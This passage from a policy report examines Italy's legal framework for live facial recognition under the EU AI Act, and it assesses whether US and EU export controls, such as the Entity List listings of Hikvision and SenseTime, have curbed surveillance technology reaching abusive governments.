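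Critics also attacked the urgent procedure, which lets police start a live search after telling the prosecutor, even orally. Police must request authorisation within 24 hours, and the prosecutor then has another 24 to decide. The AI Act requires prior authorisation but makes an exception for urgent cases, with the same 24-hour limit for the request. Padella (2026) overlooks this exception when he argues in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* that the Italian procedure evades the requirement. The Act sets no deadline for the decision, so the Italian rule is somewhat stricter on this point. Police could treat ordinary cases as urgent, however, and an oral notice leaves little evidence for checking whether they did.

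### The deletion clause

The text that Italian ministers approved in August repeated the AI Act's rule on deleting data after an unauthorised live search, but made an exception for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis" without listing the cases in which that would apply. The data protection authority had warned in July that a vague exception would seriously weaken existing safeguards, and had made its approval of the draft conditional on a clearer one. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that this dispute was one reason publication was delayed. It is uncertain whether ministers narrowed the clause before the decree appeared.

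The exception has a basis in the AI Act's recitals, under which the duty to delete does not cover input that police acquired legally under another law. This makes sense for a missing child's photograph supplied by her parents, which police should not have to destroy just because a prosecutor refused a search. But the Italian wording refers to data in general, not only to what went into the system, so police could try to rely on it to keep the footage of the crowd.

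Article 10 has a broader exception for recordings. If the prosecutor refuses permission, police must delete the results "unless they constitute evidence of a criminal offence", according to Cimmarusti's *Real-time facial recognition*. Police make these searches to find out who committed a crime, so a successful match will often be evidence of one. They can therefore often keep the results they most want, even after a refusal.

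### Has Italy started to use it?

*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), published by the trade site Biometric Update on 1 October, referred to Italy's "deployment". The decree had given police a legal basis for live searches only the day before, on 30 September, which does not establish that they had already scanned a crowd. The public will not easily find out when they do, because the register of police systems is closed.

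McConvey also noted that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which advises EU institutions and governments, is monitoring concerns about live facial recognition in several countries. In a 2019 paper on police use of the technology, the agency warned that experience with it was limited and detailed studies of its effects were lacking. The Commission gave much the same reason in 2026 for postponing its assessment of the bans.

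## Do export controls keep surveillance technology from abusive governments?

A police force outside the EU can ignore the AI Act, but it may still need chips, software or cameras from a country that can refuse to sell them. Export controls rely on that dependence. Some surveillance companies have lost suppliers and customers because of these controls, but there is little evidence that the controls have led any government to watch its people less.

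The United States introduced its first human rights export controls after a public outcry in 1974 over news that an American company was considering selling voice recognition technology to the Soviet Union, according to CSIS's *Export Controls and Human Rights*. The main US tool against surveillance companies today is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains.

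### How an Entity List entry works

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which suppliers need a licence to send items covered by US export rules. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. Members need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests, but they do not need a court to find that it did anything wrong. They can add a name by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one.

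In October 2019 the committee listed 28 Chinese organizations over the repression, mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies: the regional public security bureau, 18 subordinate bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii.

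The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) requires a licence to sell Hikvision any item subject to US export rules, and the usual exceptions are unavailable. An American company therefore needs a licence to sell Hikvision even ordinary hard drives, which it could previously have shipped to China without one. BIS presumes that it should refuse applications. It considers them case by case only for a short list of items, mostly equipment for detecting explosives or protecting people from chemical and biological agents. Selling through a distributor does not avoid the requirement if Hikvision is the end user.

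CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition* pointed out at the time that the listing imposed a licence requirement, not an embargo. After BIS listed the telecoms company Huawei earlier in 2019, it issued a general licence that let much of Huawei's American trade continue.

### Goods made outside the United States

American goods stay under US export rules wherever they are. A foreign-made product destined for China is generally covered too if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. A $10,000 server assembled in Taiwan would need a licence to go to a listed firm if it contained $3,000 of such parts, but not if it contained $2,000.

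*Banned, But Not Broken* (Hawkins, 2020), an investigation of SenseTime after its listing, described how this threshold could help American chipmakers, which often design a chip and pay a Taiwanese factory to make it. They could then claim that the American share was below 25%.

BIS has other rules that can cover foreign products made with American technology or equipment, regardless of how much American content they contain. In October 2022 it applied one to 28 organisations already on the list, including Dahua and Megvii. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that in June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under such a rule, over sensors and software produced in Germany for Huawei. That case did not involve surveillance equipment, but a European supplier to a listed camera maker could face a similar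 penalty.

### What a listing leaves alone

An Entity List entry restricts only what Hikvision can buy. The company needs no American permission to sell cameras built from Chinese parts to police in China or abroad, and the police break no US rule by installing them.

A listing also does not stop Americans from investing in the company or buying its products. In 2020 Hawkins found that Fidelity and Qualcomm were still among SenseTime's investors. The US government has used separate measures to restrict investment and purchases, including investment bans, limits on government purchases and restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic equipment for the American market. Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) attributes Hikvision's planned exit from that market to the government purchasing limits and FCC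 restrictions. The exit protects American buyers from a supplier their government distrusts, but it does not directly help people in Xinjiang.

### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

A listing also applies only to the organisations it names. In March 2023 BIS therefore added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang (Wang, *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*). At the same time, it confirmed that protecting human rights worldwide was a ground for listing. This mostly wrote existing practice into the rules, because the 2019 entries had already relied on human rights as a foreign policy interest.

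*U.S. Sanctions Tracker* (Irwin and Greve, 2025), kept for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, counted 53 companies and 21 government agencies listed in connection with the Uyghur region by July 2025. The count includes companies listed over forced labour or genetic data and omits the five Hikvision subsidiaries.

Naming companies individually is slow, and a company can change its name or form another subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS tried to solve this with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. Their stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another would be covered. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, estimate that the rule extended the restrictions to about 20,000 more companies in China alone.

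The rule lasted less than two months. China retaliated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan that October. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. An exporter can therefore still supply an unlisted Hikvision subsidiary without an Entity List licence, provided the goods are not going on to Hikvision itself.

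BIS also stopped adding names. It had added them every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024, but Koren and Spicher found no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. This was at least partly a political choice. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved more than 100 additions and that the administration had held them back to avoid friction with Beijing.

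BIS resumed adding companies to the Entity List in late November 2026, when it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms, but over the suspected diversion of AI chips, according to Pereira's *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (2026). There was only one removal in 2025 and the first half of 2026. In November 2025, BIS took one entity off the Chinese part of the list after commitments to better export compliance, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025). There is no sign that Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime or Megvii has been removed from the list.

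### The facial recognition rule that BIS proposed

The Entity List can stop sales only to buyers that somebody has already identified as abusive. In 2020 BIS began considering human rights when reviewing licence applications for almost all controlled items, but that helps only if the item needs a licence.

In 2024 BIS proposed controlling exports of facial recognition technology for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. It also proposed controlling exports to a broad class of foreign security bodies, from municipal police to detention centres, and to the private companies they hire. Brody (2024), in *US Commerce Department Steps Up To Protect Human Rights*, welcomed both proposals on behalf of the campaign group Freedom House but wanted the facial recognition control to cover all remote biometric identification. As proposed, that control might not have covered a system that recognised people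 by their walk.

BIS does not appear to have adopted either proposal. Miller & Chevalier list no such rule among BIS's main actions between January 2025 and June 2026. Its newer rules have mostly concerned computing power, including a 15 November rule on remote access to advanced chips. A police force not on any list may therefore be able to buy American crowd-scanning software that the proposal would have controlled.

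### The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative

If only one country refuses a sale, the buyer can go to another. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021 partly to address this problem, and its Code of Conduct followed in March 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) lists 24 governments that endorsed the code, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The list does not include China or Israel, where NSO Group is based.

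The text, which Australia's foreign ministry published as DFAT's *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, commits subscribers to:

- make efforts to keep their laws and enforcement fit to control exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and repressive uses, to likely abusers;
- consult companies, researchers and civil society, including vulnerable groups;
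- share information about risks and develop best practices together;
- seek assurances from recipients that they will not misuse or pass on the items;
- promote human rights checks by companies;
- help other states to do the same.

The Code leaves nearly everything that would decide a real case to national law. It contains no list of products or destinations and no test for when a risk of abuse becomes "unacceptable". If two subscribing states receive applications to export the same facial recognition system to the same interior ministry, one may approve the sale and the other may refuse it, and both can say they followed the Code. The Code also falls well short of Kaye's call to suspend exports until safeguards existed.

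It is uncertain whether the initiative is still active. BIS promised to hold a meeting on implementation later in 2023. By March 2024 the Code had 25 subscribers, only one more than at its launch, according to SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI urged the subscribers to agree on a single control list and on guidelines for judging licence applications. Little public evidence of either has appeared since, although no subscriber is known to have withdrawn.

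### Can EU companies export what the EU bans?

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 (Regulation 2021/821) is binding and requires exporters to get a licence before sending listed items outside the EU, including several kinds of spyware and interception equipment. Under Article 5, they also need a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if their national authority tells them that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a risk must report it. Unlike the Entity List, Article 5 can stop a sale to a buyer that no government has blacklisted.

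The difficulty is the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, which covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance using data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the Commission's 2024 guidelines, ordinary cameras filming public places fall outside this definition, and facial or emotion recognition software falls within it only if it was specially designed for covert surveillance. Software sold for openly monitoring a city square will therefore often fall outside the definition.

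The AI Act does not close gaps in export controls, because its bans cover only sale and use within the EU. A Dutch company may not sell software for reading employees' emotions to an employer in Rotterdam, but it may sell the same software to one in Dubai unless an export rule applies. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending the bans to EU companies that sell prohibited systems abroad, but negotiators left this out of the final Act.

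EU governments refused 67 export licences for cyber-surveillance tools in 2020 and 2021, according to SIPRI, which also noted reports that some states had approved sales to likely abusers. The refusals were for spyware and interception tools, so they provide little evidence about facial recognition exports.

### What happened to the listed companies

The published accounts of Hikvision and SenseTime give these figures, in billions of yuan:

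| Year | Hikvision revenue | Hikvision net profit | SenseTime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49.8 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| 2019 (listed in October) | 57.7 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 81.4 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| 2022 | 83.2 | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 92.5 | 12.0 | 3.8 |

Hikvision's revenue grew by 86% in six years, so the listing did not cripple the company. CSIS called it the largest global supplier of video surveillance equipment in 2019, and ChinaTechNews' *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026) still ranks it first. But its profit hardly grew over the same period, as one would expect if it had to pay more for parts and lost its more lucrative foreign customers.

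Chinese local governments also had less money for cameras after the pandemic, which could explain this too. SenseTime's fall after 2021 is equally hard to interpret, because the US Treasury banned Americans from investing in it that December. A better test would compare listed companies with similar Chinese companies that stayed off the list. Without that comparison, the figures rule out a collapse but cannot show how much faster either company would have grown had it not been listed.

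The companies had several ways to limit the damage. Hikvision stockpiled parts and looked for other suppliers before the listing took effect. A SenseTime director told Hawkins that the company had "a sufficient level of hardware reserve", and an analyst she interviewed believed that some listed companies were buying American chips from unofficial resellers abroad. CSIS expected software developers to suffer less than Hikvision, which needed specialised American components. But from 2021 to 2024 SenseTime, a software company, did worse than Hikvision, though the investment ban may partly explain this.

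The clearest success involved Sandvine, a Canadian-founded maker of network monitoring equipment. BIS listed the company in February 2024 for helping the Egyptian government monitor and censor the internet. Sandvine announced that it would leave dozens of undemocratic countries, and BIS removed it from the list that October. The listing gave the US government leverage because Sandvine depended on American suppliers and Western customers. Hikvision has a vast home market in China and a state-owned parent, so it has much less reason to stop selling to Chinese police.

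### What happened to the surveillance

Even a large loss to one company may not reduce surveillance. If Hikvision could no longer make a certain camera, the police could buy a similar one from a competitor.

The best evidence on American supply of surveillance technology to China comes from an Associated Press investigation published in September 2025. Its reporters used leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance contractor, thousands of procurement records and interviews with more than 100 people. They concluded that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state over the previous 25 years. IBM, for instance, had worked with a Chinese defence contractor to design a national policing system.

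The reporters also found that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after the sanctions and public outrage over Xinjiang. This is some evidence that export controls can reduce supply, though journalists working from documents cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from the effect of the outrage. But by then Chinese companies could build on the technology the Americans had supplied, and in some cases replace it.

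In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman used a database of international deals up to 2021 to count 201 facial recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern in American exports of AI or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies.

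These are correlations, and the database counts deals, not cameras or money. It also ends too soon after 2019 to test the listings' effect. Still, it suggests that the governments most likely to misuse facial recognition often buy it from China, which has not joined the Code. An American refusal to sell would affect them only if Chinese suppliers needed American parts.

### Rivalry, lateness and stigma

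Chinese critics regard the 2019 listings as an attack on successful competitors under the pretext of human rights. The timing helped their case, since BIS announced the listings during tense trade talks. CSIS replied that the listing was "about Xinjiang first and foremost", but conceded that it also suited Washington's aims in AI. The choice of targets supports CSIS's reply, because 20 of the 28 listed bodies were police organisations rather than commercial competitors.

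Later events have made the charge harder to dismiss. The US suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the latest extension to the same truce. If the US will lift restrictions in exchange for unrelated concessions, a company has less reason to think that treating Uyghurs better would free it from them. This does not prove the original motive was false, since officials may have cared about Xinjiang in 2019 and their successors may care more about trade.

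The complaint that the listings came too late is stronger, because refusing to sell parts does not remove cameras already installed. China began its "strike hard" campaign in Xinjiang in 2014, five years before BIS acted. By early 2019 a Dutch security researcher had found an unsecured database with location data on more than 2.6 million people there, held by SenseNets, a company SenseTime co-founded. BIS listed SenseNets only in 2020.

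Defenders of the listings can still argue that higher costs can slow future expansion, because police will need to replace and upgrade those cameras and each new generation of software needs better chips. A public accusation by the US government may also frighten off partners, although the evidence is mixed. After the listing, MIT said it would review its relationship with SenseTime, but it kept the company's donations. Uyghur activists disagreed about the value of the sanctions. Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project called them the most concrete response to the crisis up to then, while Otkur Arslan, an activist in the Netherlands, told Hawkins that they were "symbolic at best" and that he had seen no improvement in Xinjiang.
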